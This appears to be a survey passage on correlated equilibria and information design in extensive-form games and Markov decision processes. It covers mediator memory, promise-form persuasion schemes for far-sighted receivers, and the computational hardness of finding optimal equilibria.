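The theorem is useful to outside analysts as well as designers. Makris and Renou describe central banks that hold weekly auctions to lend to financial institutions. An analyst can read the auction rules but has little idea what each institution knows about the others' past bids. The analyst can still compute the Bayes correlated equilibria of the auction game to find every outcome consistent with some assumption about what the institutions know.

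Makris and Renou also apply the theorem to a single person who makes a series of choices while an analyst watches. The analyst knows her payoffs but not what she knew when she chose, and he wants to know whether her choices could have been optimal. De Oliveira and Lamba had answered this question assuming that her information did not depend on her own earlier choices, which rules out cases such as paying for a medical test to learn the result. Makris and Renou drop that assumption. They show that a series of choices could have been optimal unless she had a plan for deviating that would have improved on it whatever the state and whatever she would have learned after deviating. The plan must also never do worse than following any other series of recommendations.

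### Signals that only inform

The theorem depends on how one defines an extra signal. In a single round, one can define it either as a rule for choosing the signal given the facts, or as any joint probability distribution over signals and facts that leaves the probabilities of the facts unchanged. These definitions are equivalent because the facts are already settled when the players receive their signals, so one can always recover the rule from the joint distribution.

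In a game with several stages, the definition by joint distribution lets in too much. In Makris and Renou's example, a player chooses action 0 or 1, and chance then draws a good or a bad result. The result is good with probability 1/2 after action 0 and 1/6 after action 1. She gets 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. Before she acts, she receives signal 0 or signal 1 with equal probability, and the chance of a good result is as follows:

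| | After signal 0 | After signal 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Action 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The averages match the base game, so this signal passes the joint-distribution test. If she matches her action to the signal, she gets a good result with probability (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3. But in the base game, chance draws the result only after she acts, so no information could raise her chances above 1/2. The signal in the table changes the odds, which even a mediator that sees everything cannot do, because it can only send messages. Makris and Renou therefore define an expansion by a rule for choosing signals.

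Redrawing the tree can sometimes turn such a signal into genuine information. In another of their examples, chance tosses one coin at each of two stages, and a signal at the first stage reveals whether the two will match. No signal can reveal this before the second toss has happened, but one can if chance tosses both coins at the start and the second stays hidden. They note that this repair does not always work, as in the example of the player with two actions. Repairing that game would require fixing in advance what each action would lead to, and the base game does not specify how those two hypothetical results are related.

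### When the players see everything themselves

Letting the mediator see past actions may add nothing if the players see them too. *Characterization of correlated equilibria in stochastic games* (Solan, 2001) studies games in which the players act simultaneously at each stage, their actions affect the next state, and everyone sees all past states and actions. It compares two kinds of mediator, called devices. A general communication device receives private messages from the players and can base its signals on those messages and on past play. An autonomous correlation device receives no messages and observes nothing about the game, so its signals can depend only on its own earlier signals. Solan proves that the two devices allow the same equilibrium payoffs.

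The preprint, Solan (2000), in *Rationality and Extensive Form Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, explains how a device that sees nothing can do so well. It doesn't know which position the players have reached, so it sends each of them a list with a recommendation for every possible history, and they look up the one that applies. It cannot detect disobedience either, so at each stage it reveals what it recommended to everyone at the previous stage. The players compare this with what they saw and punish anyone who disobeyed. (Solan calls the result an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, but his definition differs from the EFCE of von Stengel and Forges.)

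Solan illustrates this with a game of two stages. The first stage has these payoffs:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| B | Go to stage 2 | 0, 0 | 1, −4 |

At stage 2, only player 2 moves. If he plays L, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets −1. If he plays R, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets −2. The only correlated equilibrium gives player 1 an average payoff of 1 and player 2 an average payoff of 0.

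Now suppose the device recommends T to player 1 with probability x and B otherwise, and always recommends L to player 2. If play reaches stage 2, the device tells player 2 what it recommended to player 1. He plays L if that recommendation was B and R if it was T.

1. If player 1 hears T, she gets 1 by obeying. If she plays B instead, player 2 finds out at stage 2 and she gets 0.
2. If she hears B, she gets 3 by obeying, the highest payoff in the game.
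3. At the first stage, player 2 expects x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1 from L, 0 from C and 2x − 4(1 − x) = 6x − 4 from R. L is therefore best when x is between 1/2 and 3/4.

With x = 5/8, player 1 gets 7/4 on average and player 2 gets 1/4, so both do better than in the correlated equilibrium. The scheme deters player 1 in the same way as the one that gave her 5/2, but here the device never sees an action. Player 2 can tell that she played B because the game has reached stage 2. He lacks only the recommendation, and the device supplies it. (Punishing her costs him 1, which raises a question of credibility.)

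The device must wait until stage 2 to reveal its recommendation. If player 2 knew from the start that player 1 had been told to play T, he would choose R at the first stage and get 2 instead of 1. Makris and Renou state that in games where chance settles all states and signals at the first stage and the players see all past actions, the mediator could just as well give each player a whole strategy at the start. Solan's game is a counterexample. It has no states or signals and player 2 sees everything, yet the whole-strategy version allows only the payoffs 1 and 0.

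Solan identifies a class of games in which a mediator that sends only one signal, before play, can support every payoff that the other devices can. In these games, no player's punishment level depends on what has happened so far. A player's punishment level is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold her if they act together. Solan's two-stage game falls outside this class because player 1's punishment level is 1/2 at the start and 0 at stage 2.

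Solan's equivalence fails when players do not see past actions, as Makris and Renou show with the T and B game. Player 2 does not know what player 1 did or heard. An autonomous device can tell him only what she heard, which leaves her with a payoff of 1, whereas a mediator that sees her action can get her 5/2. If player 2 could see the action himself, he would never answer B with L, and player 1 could get no more than 2, even with a mediator that saw everything.

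### Changing the order of moves

Makris and Renou take the order of moves as given, and their results depend on it. Suppose player 2 chooses between L and R first, and player 1 then chooses between T and B, with the same payoffs as before. Nobody moves after player 1, so the mediator cannot punish her for playing B. She plays B, player 2 plays R, and each gets 1 however much the mediator sees. The two versions of the game have the same payoff table, so a method that uses only the table cannot distinguish them.

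In *Sequential Information Design*, Doval and Ely (2020) ask what an analyst can predict without knowing the order of moves or the players' private information. They characterize every outcome that could arise in an equilibrium of some extensive-form game with some information structure, and call their concept coordinated equilibrium. The same analysis applies to a designer who can choose the order of moves as well as the information.

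In the T and B game, an analyst who knew only the payoff table could still conclude that player 1's average payoff is between 1 and 5/2, provided each player chose his or her own action. Player 1 can guarantee herself 1 by playing B. Player 2 can guarantee himself 1 by playing R, and the argument for the upper limit used no other fact about the game.

Doval and Ely admit only extensive forms that meet three conditions, which they call "no delegation", "know your action" and "no partial commitments". Their *Supplement to "Sequential Information Design"* (2020) gives three games that each violate one condition and satisfy the other two. Each game has an equilibrium that their concept cannot reproduce.

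Which approach fits depends on how much of the game is known. Makris and Renou argue that considering other auction formats makes no sense when a central bank has already announced the one it will use, but they concede that it was hard to write down a definite game for the Brexit negotiations between the United Kingdom and the European Union. Their own approach has the advantage when players' actions affect later states, because Doval and Ely's approach does not allow such effects. For example, if two firms invest before they merge, their investments affect how much the merger is worth.

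## One receiver who plans ahead: remembering the receiver's own past

When there is only one receiver, the mediator cannot pass information from one receiver to another, but it can still remember which positions she has been through and what she did there. Whether this memory helps depends on how far ahead she plans.

Computer scientists usually study the question in a Markov decision process instead of a game tree. At each step the receiver is in one of a finite set of states and chooses an action, which earns her a reward and, together with the current state, determines the probabilities of the next state. These probabilities don't depend on how she reached the current state, so two routes that would stay separate in a tree can lead to the same state.

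*Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) adds a mediator to a process with a fixed number of steps, H. Each step goes as follows.

1. The mediator and the receiver both see the current state, s.
2. Chance draws a fact θ with probability μ(θ | s), and only the mediator sees it.
3. The mediator recommends an action, following a rule to which it has committed in advance.
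4. The receiver takes an action a. She gets r(s, a, θ), the mediator gets v(s, a, θ), and the process moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a, θ).

Here "state" means the position of the process, which is public. The hidden fact θ corresponds to guilt or innocence in the prosecutor's case.

A memoryless (or "Markovian") scheme recommends action a in state s with probability φ(a | s, θ), which may also depend on the step number. In a history-dependent scheme, the probability is φ(a | τ, θ), where τ lists all the states and actions so far. Bernasconi and colleagues note that τ can leave out the earlier values of θ without making the mediator worse off. In their model, a receiver who disobeys gets no further recommendations.

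### A receiver who looks one step ahead

A short-sighted, or myopic, receiver takes the action with the highest expected reward at the current step. This receiver can represent a stream of people who each appear once, such as the users of an app. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that a memoryless scheme can do as well as any other when the receiver is myopic.

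Whether a short-sighted receiver obeys in state s depends only on what the mediator does in state s. For each state one can therefore work out the set X(s) of all joint distributions over θ and a that obedient recommendations can produce. The mediator's problem is to pick one distribution x from this set in each state, as if it were choosing an action itself. If γ is the factor by which it discounts the future, its best total reward from s onwards satisfies

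V(s) = max over x in X(s) of [v(s, x) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, x) V(s′)],

where v(s, x) and p(s′ | s, x) are averages over x. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with the mediator as the decision-maker. The best choice in such a process never depends on anything but the current state, and Gan and colleagues compute it in polynomial time by linear programming.

*Markov Persuasion Processes and Reinforcement Learning* (Wu et al., 2022) studies a similar problem. *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs* (Iyer, Xu and Zu, 2023) describes the 2022 model as one long-lived sender who faces a stream of short-sighted receivers over a fixed number of steps. The sender in that model has to learn as it goes, and its total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than the square root of T.

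### The driver and the airport

A far-sighted receiver counts her future rewards too. Bernasconi and colleagues give a three-step example in which a mediator then needs to know where she has been. They suggest reading it as a ride-sharing platform (the mediator) advising a driver (the receiver). At the first step, chance decides with equal probability whether she gets a fare to the airport. At the second, a driver with a fare takes it there, while a driver without one chooses between driving there empty and staying in town. At the third, a driver at the airport either waits for a long trip or takes a short one. Waiting pays off for her half the time, and only the platform knows when. With names added for the actions, the rewards are:

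| Situation | Action | Driver gets | Platform gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a fare | Drive to the airport | 10 | 0 |
| No fare | Drive to the airport | −10 | 0 |
| No fare | Stay in town | 0 | 0 |
| At the airport, waiting pays off | Wait | 20 | 0 |
| At the airport, waiting pays off | Short trip | 0 | 20 |
| At the airport, waiting does not pay off | Wait | −20 | 100 |
| At the airport, waiting does not pay off | Short trip | 0 | 20 |

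Let y be the probability that the platform recommends waiting when waiting pays off, and x the probability that it recommends waiting when waiting does not. A driver at the airport who obeys has an expected payoff of 10(y − x), and she obeys there as long as y ≥ x. The platform's expected payoff is then 20 − 10y + 40x.

The platform would most like to set y = x = 1, telling her nothing. It then expects 50 from each driver at the airport, and she expects 0. But a driver without a fare loses 10 on the way, so she will come only if she expects at least 10 there. For that, the platform must set y = 1 and x = 0, telling her the truth, and it then expects only 10.

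A memoryless scheme must use the same x and y for every driver at the airport. If the platform tells drivers nothing, only those with fares come, and it gets ½ × 50 = 25 on average. If it tells them the truth, everyone comes and it gets 10. Any scheme in between earns less from the drivers with fares and still doesn't attract the others, so 25 is the most the platform can get.

A platform that remembers how each driver arrived can tell the truth to those who came empty and say nothing to those who came with a fare. It then gets ½ × 50 + ½ × 10 = 30. The platform has to offer more to the driver who came empty because she could have stayed in town and came only because of what it would do for her later, whereas the driver with a fare would have come anyway.

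With a short-sighted driver, the platform would get 25 whether or not it had a record of her route. Without a fare, she would compare 0 for staying in town with −10 for going to the airport, so she would stay whatever the platform planned to do there.

### Why the best memoryless scheme is hard to find

Restricting the mediator to memoryless schemes also makes its problem harder to solve. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that the best memoryless scheme for a far-sighted receiver is NP-hard to approximate beyond a certain constant factor, even if she tolerates small losses from obeying. They prove it by encoding the vertex cover problem, which is to find the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link.

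The receiver starts in one of two places with equal probability. From the first, she can take a reward of 1 and stop, or enter the network at a random link, which pays the mediator 1 and her nothing yet. She then moves to either end of that link. From the second, she goes straight to a random point. At every point she can guess a hidden coin toss or play safe. Guessing pays her 1 if she is right and pays the mediator nothing. Playing safe pays each of them ½.

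She will enter the network from the first starting place only if she is sure of getting 1 there, so the mediator must reveal the coin at one or both ends of every link. The points where it does so form a vertex cover. But the mediator also wants receivers from the second starting place to play safe, and they won't at points where it reveals the coin. If the cover has k of the n points, the mediator gets 3/4 − k/(4n), so it does best with the smallest cover. With three points in a row joined by two links, the middle point alone is a cover, and the mediator gets 2/3.

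The hard part of the problem was choosing a single way to treat people with different pasts. A mediator with a memory doesn't have to do this. It reveals the coin to everyone who came through a link and to nobody who came directly, and it gets 3/4.

Gan and colleagues had already proved a stronger result for processes that never end. Let λ be the number of states in which the mediator knows something the receiver doesn't. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a memoryless scheme that earns at least 1/λ^(1−c) of the best memoryless payoff, for any constant c > 0. The problem remains hard to approximate even if the scheme can look back a fixed number of steps.

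They get around this by aiming for a lower payoff, the one the mediator could get if the receiver planned ahead but assumed that it would never advise her again. Her expected future reward from each state would then be a fixed number, and adding it to her immediate reward reduces the problem to the short-sighted case. The mediator can get the same payoff from a far-sighted receiver, who does expect future advice, by giving the same advice and threatening to stop advising her if she disobeys. To do this, the mediator needs to remember only whether she followed its last recommendation.

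In one of the paper's examples, the receiver guesses a hidden fact in s₀ and moves on to s₁. From there she can go back for another guess or continue to s₂, where the mediator wants her. A short-sighted receiver who always learns the fact continues to s₂, and the mediator gets 6. A far-sighted one keeps going back for more rewards from guessing, and the mediator gets only 4/3. If the mediator's advice in s₀ is right only 55 percent of the time, the far-sighted receiver continues to s₂ and the mediator gets 5.55. With the threat, the mediator can tell her the truth in s₀ and still get 6.

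The threat is less useful at the airport. A driver without a fare who expects no further advice also expects to gain nothing from the airport, so she stays in town, and Gan and colleagues' method would give the platform only 25. To reach 30, the platform has to promise her something.

Gan and colleagues also tested their schemes on randomly generated processes, typically with ten states, ten actions and ten values of θ. The mediator's payoff was well above what it got without advice and, when its interests and the receiver's were aligned, close to what it would get with full control. It made little difference whether the receiver was short-sighted or planned ahead without counting on future advice. Gan and colleagues attribute this to the random rewards, which make every action equally promising for the future on average. These tests are therefore little guide to cases like the airport, where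 one action brings a lower reward now but higher rewards later.

### Replacing the history with a promise

A history-dependent scheme can be enormous because the mediator needs a rule for every possible history. With ten states and ten actions, there are 10¹⁹ possible histories by the tenth step. Bernasconi and colleagues avoid this with what they call a promise-form scheme, which replaces the history with a single number, ι. This number is the least total reward that the receiver can expect from now on if she obeys.

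1. The mediator starts with a promise of 0.
2. At each step, it recommends an action with probability φ(a | s, ι, θ), which depends on the current state, the current promise and the hidden fact.
3. After recommending a and seeing the next state s′, it replaces the promise with g(s, a, ι, s′) and carries on.

In the airport example, the platform's promise on arrival is 0 for a driver with a fare and 10 for a driver without one. The platform no longer needs to know which route she took.

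Writing down a promise doesn't guarantee that the mediator will keep it, so the scheme must also satisfy an honesty condition. For every step, state and promise,

Σ_θ Σ_a μ(θ | s) φ(a | s, ι, θ) [r(s, a, θ) + Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a, θ) g(s, a, ι, s′)] ≥ ι.

The receiver's reward now, plus what the mediator promises her for later, must be worth at least what the mediator has already promised her. At the airport, a promise of 10 meets this condition because learning the truth is worth ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10 to the driver.

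If the mediator keeps its promises, the obedience constraint also becomes a condition on one step at a time. Let W(s′) be the most that the receiver can expect from state s′ onwards without any advice. For every recommended action a and every alternative b,

Σ_θ μ(θ | s) φ(a | s, ι, θ) [r(s, a, θ) + Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a, θ) g(s, a, ι, s′)] ≥ Σ_θ μ(θ | s) φ(a | s, ι, θ) [r(s, b, θ) + Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, b, θ) W(s′)].

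For the driver without a fare, this becomes −10 + 10 ≥ 0. She doesn't need to work out everything the platform might do at the airport, because she already knows from the promise what it will be worth to her.

Bernasconi and colleagues prove that a promise-form scheme can always match the best history-dependent one. Suppose two histories lead to the same state at the same step, and the receiver expects the same future reward after both. The mediator can then follow both histories with whichever continuation earns it more. This doesn't affect the receiver's reasons to obey at earlier steps, which depended only on how much she expected to get. It doesn't affect her reasons to obey later either, because what she could get on her own depends on the state and not on how she reached it.

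To find the best scheme, the method works backwards from the last step. It fills in a table M_h(s, ι) with the most that the mediator can earn from step h onwards if it starts in state s and owes the receiver ι. Each entry is the maximum, over the current recommendations and the promises for the next step, of

Σ_θ Σ_a μ(θ | s) φ(a | θ) [v(s, a, θ) + Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a, θ) M_{h+1}(s′, q(a, s′))],

where q(a, s′) is the next promise and both conditions must hold. If the mediator cannot keep a promise, the entry is minus infinity. The airport example needs only four lines:

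| Step | Situation | Promise | What the platform does | Its future reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | At the airport | ι, from 0 to 10 | Sets y = 1 and x = 1 − ι/10 | 50 − 4ι |
| 2 | Has a fare | 0 | Promises 0 at the airport | 50 |
| 2 | No fare | 0 | Recommends the airport and promises 10 there | 10 |
| 1 | Start | 0 | Waits to see whether she gets a fare | 30 |

The first line shows that each unit of reward promised to the driver lowers the platform's payoff by 4. The platform promises rewards only to drivers who wouldn't otherwise come.

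Bernasconi and colleagues scale each step's reward to lie between 0 and 1, so in general a promise could be any number between 0 and H, and the table would be infinite. They therefore allow only multiples of a small number δ. The problem in each cell is still difficult, because it multiplies the probabilities of the recommendations by promises that can take only certain values. They first let the mediator choose its next promise by lottery, which gives a problem they can solve in polynomial time. They then replace the lottery with its average, rounded down to a multiple of δ. The table entries are concave in the promise, so a sure promise is at least as good for the mediator as a lottery with the same average.

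Because of rounding, the receiver may get slightly less than the mediator promised, and these errors add up over the steps. With δ = ε/(2H), she can gain at most ε by disobeying. The running time is polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the problem. For ten steps and ε = 0.1, there are about 2,000 possible promises, compared with the 10¹⁹ histories.

The mediator earns at least as much as under the best exactly obedient scheme, but only if the receiver ignores gains of up to ε. For example, a driver who overlooked a loss of ε would come to the airport for a promise of 10 − ε, and the platform would keep an extra 4ε. The theorem gives no bound on what the mediator can earn in polynomial time from a receiver who acts on every gain, however small.

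Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, treat Gan and colleagues' threats and Bernasconi and colleagues' promises as two bargaining tactics. They point out that a receiver who knows the mediator's payoffs can bargain too, for example by ignoring all advice unless the scheme gives her a fair share. The driver would have reason to try this, because she averages 5 under both the memoryless scheme and the history-dependent one, the same as she would get with no advice.

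### Writing the process out as a tree

The gap in difficulty between short-sighted and far-sighted receivers depends on how the problem is represented. In a game tree, each node has only one history, so a scheme that depends only on the current node already accounts for the whole past. The airport appears as two nodes, one after each route, so the platform can treat the two cases differently without extra memory.

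Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm finds the best scheme for a mediator with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, even if the players plan ahead. Gan and colleagues' reduction handles short-sighted receivers on the same tree. So neither problem is NP-hard unless P = NP.

In the vertex cover example, the difficulty disappears because the mediator no longer has to treat the copies of a point alike, not simply because the tree is bigger. If a network has n points and m links, the tree contains n copies of the points for receivers who come directly and 2m for those who come through a link, so three points and two links give seven copies. The tree is hardly larger than the original process.

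In a long process, however, the tree may have a node for each of the 10¹⁹ histories, so even a method that takes time polynomial in the size of the tree is too slow to use. Promise-form schemes are needed because they work directly on the compact description.

A memoryless scheme also retains less information than an imperfect-recall mediator, which remembers its conversation with the driver and so knows how she reached the airport. The perfect-recall and imperfect-recall mediators would therefore both get 30, while a mediator that also forgot this conversation could get at most 25.

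### When receivers know only part of the past

So far the receiver has always known the current state. Iyer and colleagues study short-sighted receivers who don't know it and who see the history only after a delay. A receiver with a lag of 0 knows everything up to the previous step, and each additional unit of lag hides one more step. The mediator sees everything, including the current state. Iyer and colleagues prove that the mediator's best payoff never falls as the lag grows, and is highest when receivers know nothing about the past.

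A series of trials shows why. Suppose a defendant is guilty with probability 0.7 if the previous one was guilty and 0.1 if the previous one was innocent. In the long run, a quarter of defendants are guilty. Each case has a new judge, who again must be at least 50 percent sure of guilt to convict, so the prosecutor can get a conviction with twice the judge's initial probability of guilt, up to 100 percent.

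| What the judge knows | Probability of guilt after a guilty case | Probability of guilt after an innocent case | Conviction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous case (lag 0) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 40% |
| The case before that (lag 1) | 0.52 | 0.16 | 49% |
| The case before that (lag 2) | 0.412 | 0.196 | 50% |
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

A judge who knows that the previous defendant was guilty is more confident than she needs to be to convict, and the prosecutor cannot use that extra confidence to win more convictions in other cases. When her information is two cases old, she is never that confident, and the prosecutor loses nothing.

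The lag also affects what the mediator has to remember. Iyer and colleagues show that the best scheme does not depend on the past if receivers know nothing about it. If receivers know all of it, the best scheme depends on the previous state and action as well as the current state, because the previous state and action determine what a receiver believes before she hears the advice. For lags in between, it is not clear that a best scheme exists, and finding the best one that uses a fixed number of past steps requires solving a problem whose size grows exponentially with the lag. But they show that a scheme that does not depend on the past can come close to the best possible payoff once the lag is long enough.

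If receivers have seen past messages but not past states, their belief about the current state can replace the history. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025) uses this approach, which goes back to Ely and to Renault, Solan and Vieille, for a state that changes by itself. At each step, the mediator splits the current belief into several possible beliefs that average out to it, and earns a payoff that depends on which one results. That belief, updated for how the state may have changed, is the starting point for the next step. In the trials, a judge who hears "convict" is 50 percent sure of guilt, so her successor starts at 40 percent. After "acquit", the successor starts at 10 percent. The prosecutor again gets convictions in half of all cases, because no judge starts above 50 percent. The belief records only what the receivers have learned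 and includes no promises, since short-sighted receivers have no use for them.

Far-sighted receivers remain the harder case in recent work. *Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026), which applies lessons from one persuasion task to the next, still assumes a stream of short-sighted receivers in its Markov processes. In *Messaging Strategies for Incentivizing Agents in Dynamic Systems*, Sun and Nayyar (2025) allow several receivers whose actions change the state. They work backwards, solving a linear program for each step and each body of shared information. This method finds the best scheme when the receivers are short-sighted, but when they plan ahead, it finds a scheme they will follow and there may be a better one.

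In the airport example, a method that works backwards and always picks the mediator's best continuation will have the platform tell drivers nothing at the airport, even if it knows how they got there, because silence then earns 50 and the truth only 10. Drivers without fares then stay away, and the platform is back to earning 25. To earn 30, it must remember what it promised a driver and keep that promise once she arrives, even though breaking it would then earn more.

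## Computing the best scheme, and what benchmark games show

The witness and judge game is small enough to solve by hand. In a larger game, a computer has to search for the mediator's best scheme, and what the mediator remembers also affects how hard that search is.

### From best responses to a linear program

In Zhang and Sandholm's augmented game, the mediator maximizes u_M(m, d), the expected payoff from its strategy m when everyone is honest and obedient, subject to u_i(m, e_i, d_−i) ≤ u_i(m, d) for every player i and every alternative strategy e_i. As written, this is not a linear program, because the chance of reaching a leaf is a product of the probabilities at each step, which makes payoffs nonlinear in the mediator's probabilities. There are also too many constraints, because a player with 20 information sets and two actions at each has more than a million pure strategies.

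To get rid of the products, one describes the mediator's strategy by weights. The weight m[z] of a leaf z is the probability that the mediator makes every recommendation on the path to z. Player i's expected payoff is then

Σ_z m[z] e_i[z] p(z) u_i(z),

where e_i[z] is the corresponding weight for her own choices, p(z) is the probability of the chance moves on the path, and the sum covers the leaves that play can reach when everyone else is honest and obedient. For a fixed e_i, this is linear in m. The weights have to fit together, so at each of the mediator's information sets, the weights of the possible recommendations must add up to the weight of getting there. This works only if the mediator has perfect recall. Every position in an information set then follows the same earlier recommendations, so the weight of getting there is a single number.

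Linear programming duality removes the long list of strategies. For each of player i's information sets I, one adds a variable v(I) and requires, for every action a at I,

v(I) ≥ Σ_z m[z] p(z) u_i(z) + Σ_I′ v(I′).

The first sum covers the leaves she can reach after a without moving again, and the second covers the information sets where she might move next. Together, these inequalities make v(I) at least as large as the most she could get from I onwards, weighted by the probability of reaching I. One last inequality requires the values at her first information sets, plus anything she gets at leaves where she never moves, to total at most u_i(m, d). Her best-response values satisfy all of these inequalities if she has no profitable deviation, and no choice of v does if she has one. The player with 20 information sets now needs 41 inequalities instead of a million.

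In the witness and judge game, let the mediator have perfect recall and an information advantage. As before, the mediator recommends conviction with probability y if the defendant is guilty and x if he is innocent. The judge can hear either of two recommendations, so she has two values, one for each.

- After "convict", she gets 0.3y by convicting and 0.7x by acquitting, so v(convict) must be at least as large as both.
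- After "acquit", she gets 0.3(1 − y) by convicting and 0.7(1 − x) by acquitting, so v(acquit) must be at least as large as both.
- The two values must add up to no more than 0.3y + 0.7(1 − x), her payoff from obeying.

This forces v(convict) = 0.3y and v(acquit) = 0.7(1 − x), which gives back the obedience constraints 0.3y ≥ 0.7x and 0.7(1 − x) ≥ 0.3(1 − y). Maximizing 0.3y + 0.7x subject to these constraints gives the prosecutor's rule. If the mediator forgets the witness, the program is the same except for one more condition, x = y, which reduces the conviction rate to zero.

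The size of the program depends on how players can deviate. For communication equilibrium, it grows in proportion to n|H||Σ|, where n is the number of players, |H| is the number of positions in the original tree and |Σ| is the number of sequences of information sets and actions that players can go through. |Σ| can be nearly as large as |H|, so the program can be roughly quadratic in the size of the tree. Under full certification, a player can deviate only at an information set she has actually reached. The augmented game then has at most |H|BD positions, where B is the largest number of actions at any position and D is the depth of the tree. Zhang and Sandholm describe this as almost linear in the size of the original game.

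### Why forgetting makes the search hard

In the judge's case, forgetting added only one equation, which is easy to include in a linear program. When several players get recommendations, such equations may not be enough.

Suppose chance picks two of three players, Ann, Ben and Cara, with each pair equally likely. These two move in alphabetical order, and each chooses heads or tails without knowing who else is playing or what they chose. All three players get 1 if the two choices differ and 0 if they match. A mediator that remembers its conversations tells the first player "heads" and the second "tails", and everyone always gets 1. A forgetful mediator needs one plan that names a choice for each of the three players. At least two of those choices match, so the plan fails for at least one of the three pairs, and the players get at most 2/3 on average.

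A linear program for this problem might require that Ann hear "heads" equally often whether her partner is Ben or Cara, and likewise for the others. These equations still allow probabilities under which every pair gets opposite recommendations and each player hears "heads" half the time. Everyone would then get a payoff of 1, but no distribution over plans produces these probabilities. The program needs further conditions to rule them out, and the number of such conditions can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

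With more players and a list of pairs that chance might pick, the forgetful mediator has to split the players into two groups that separate as many of the listed pairs as possible. This is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard. The problem is hard because the mediator's clerks can agree on a plan beforehand but cannot talk during play. The players' incentives don't add to the difficulty, since they all want what the mediator wants.

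According to Zhang and colleagues' 2022 paper on correlated equilibria, von Stengel and Forges proved that finding the best EFCE is NP-hard, even with two players and chance moves or with three players and no chance moves. The same holds for EFCCE and NFCCE. EFCE is imperfect-recall persuasion without private information, so finding the best scheme for a persuader with imperfect recall is at least as hard. Celli and colleagues' hardness result for three or more receivers is consistent with this. Zhang and Sandholm conclude that, within their family of equilibrium notions, the computation is hard because the mediator has imperfect recall.

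The best equilibrium is hard to find. A computer can find some EFCE in polynomial time, but it may be a poor one for the mediator.

The best scheme is also easy to compute in some games. In two-player games without chance moves, equations relating the players' probabilities are sufficient, because any set of probabilities that satisfies them comes from an actual distribution over plans. Farina and Sandholm extended this result to a wider class they call triangle-free games, which includes all two-player games where everyone sees the chance moves.

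### Beliefs in place of plans

For the remaining games, one method gives the forgetful mediator a substitute for memory. Imagine that the clerks have a manager who knows only what is common knowledge among the players. Before each move, the manager issues a prescription that gives a recommendation for every information set the player might be at. He doesn't find out which recommendation applied, but he never forgets anything, so he has perfect recall and we can describe his strategies with weights as before.

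The manager tracks a belief, meaning the set of tree positions still possible given the public facts and his past prescriptions. If two histories lead to the same belief, he has the same options after both, so the method merges them. The result is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which is like a tree except that branches can rejoin. The team belief DAG applies this to a team with a common goal. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues extended it to players with their own interests and called the result the correlation DAG. The correlation DAG also contains the positions that play would reach if someone disobeyed, because checking obedience requires knowing what the others would then do.

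The price is that the manager chooses among whole prescriptions, and their number grows exponentially with the number of private situations they must cover. Zhang and colleagues measure this by k, the largest number of private situations, counted across all players, that are possible at once given what is common knowledge. If b is the largest number of actions at any decision and d is the depth of the tree, the number of links in the graph is at most the following, apart from factors that are polynomial in the size of the game:

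| Equilibrium | Bound | With b = 3, d = 10, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| NFCCE | (b + 1)^k | about 66,000 |
| EFCCE | (b + d − 2)^k | about 210 million |
| EFCE | (bd)^k | about 660 billion |

These are worst cases, and real games can be much easier. In the smallest Battleship game tested, k is also 8, but the EFCE graph has only 20,226 links.

The bounds for EFCCE and EFCE involve the depth because a player can leave the mediator at many points, not only at the start. Zhang and colleagues show that this is unavoidable under a standard conjecture. No representation of the mediator's options under either notion can limit its exponential growth to k alone, even with two players and a fixed number of actions. They note that the best equilibrium might still be found without such a representation, but they know of no method that does so.

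When k is large, column generation is an alternative for two-player games. It starts with a few correlated strategies and finds the best equilibrium that mixes them. It then adds the strategy that would improve the result most, and repeats until no addition helps. Column generation ran out of memory on a Battleship game with k = 12, where the DAG method found the best EFCE in 57 minutes. On a ridesharing game with k = 44, the DAG method ran out of memory, while column generation took under seven minutes.

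### The mediator against a deviator

A linear program can also be too large to solve when its size is polynomial. In their 2023 paper on learning, Zhang and colleagues therefore turned the problem into a zero-sum game, a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The mediator proposes a scheme, and an opponent called the deviator looks for profitable ways to break it on behalf of the players. The mediator's payoff is

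u_M(m, d) − λ Σ_i [u_i(m, e_i, d_−i) − u_i(m, d)].

The expression in square brackets is what player i gains from the deviation e_i, and λ sets how heavily that gain counts against the mediator. If λ is large enough, the mediator's best strategies in this game are exactly its best schemes.

The judge's case shows why λ must be large enough. With y fixed at 1, raising x above 3/7 increases the probability of conviction by 0.7 per unit of x. It also increases the judge's gain from acquitting when told to convict by 0.7 per unit, which subtracts 0.7λ from the mediator's objective. If λ is 1/2, the mediator recommends convicting everyone and gets 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8 after the penalty, but the judge would not obey that scheme. If λ is greater than 1, the mediator stops at x = 3/7 and gets 0.6.

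Computers can solve zero-sum games well by having both sides play many rounds and adjust after each one to keep their regret small. A side's regret is how much more it would have earned with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If both sides have little regret per round, the average of the mediator's strategies is close to its best scheme.

How fast this happens depends on λ. The players' remaining gains from deviating shrink in proportion to 1/λ, but a larger λ also widens the range of payoffs, so standard methods leave regret per round of about λ/√T after T rounds. With λ = T^(1/4), both errors are about T^(−1/4). "Optimistic" methods, which use the last round to predict the next, reduce the regret per round to about λ/T. With λ = √T, both errors are then about T^(−1/2), so cutting them tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds instead of 10,000 times as many. Zhang and colleagues also prove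 that the mediator's latest strategy, without any averaging, can converge at the slower T^(−1/4) rate.

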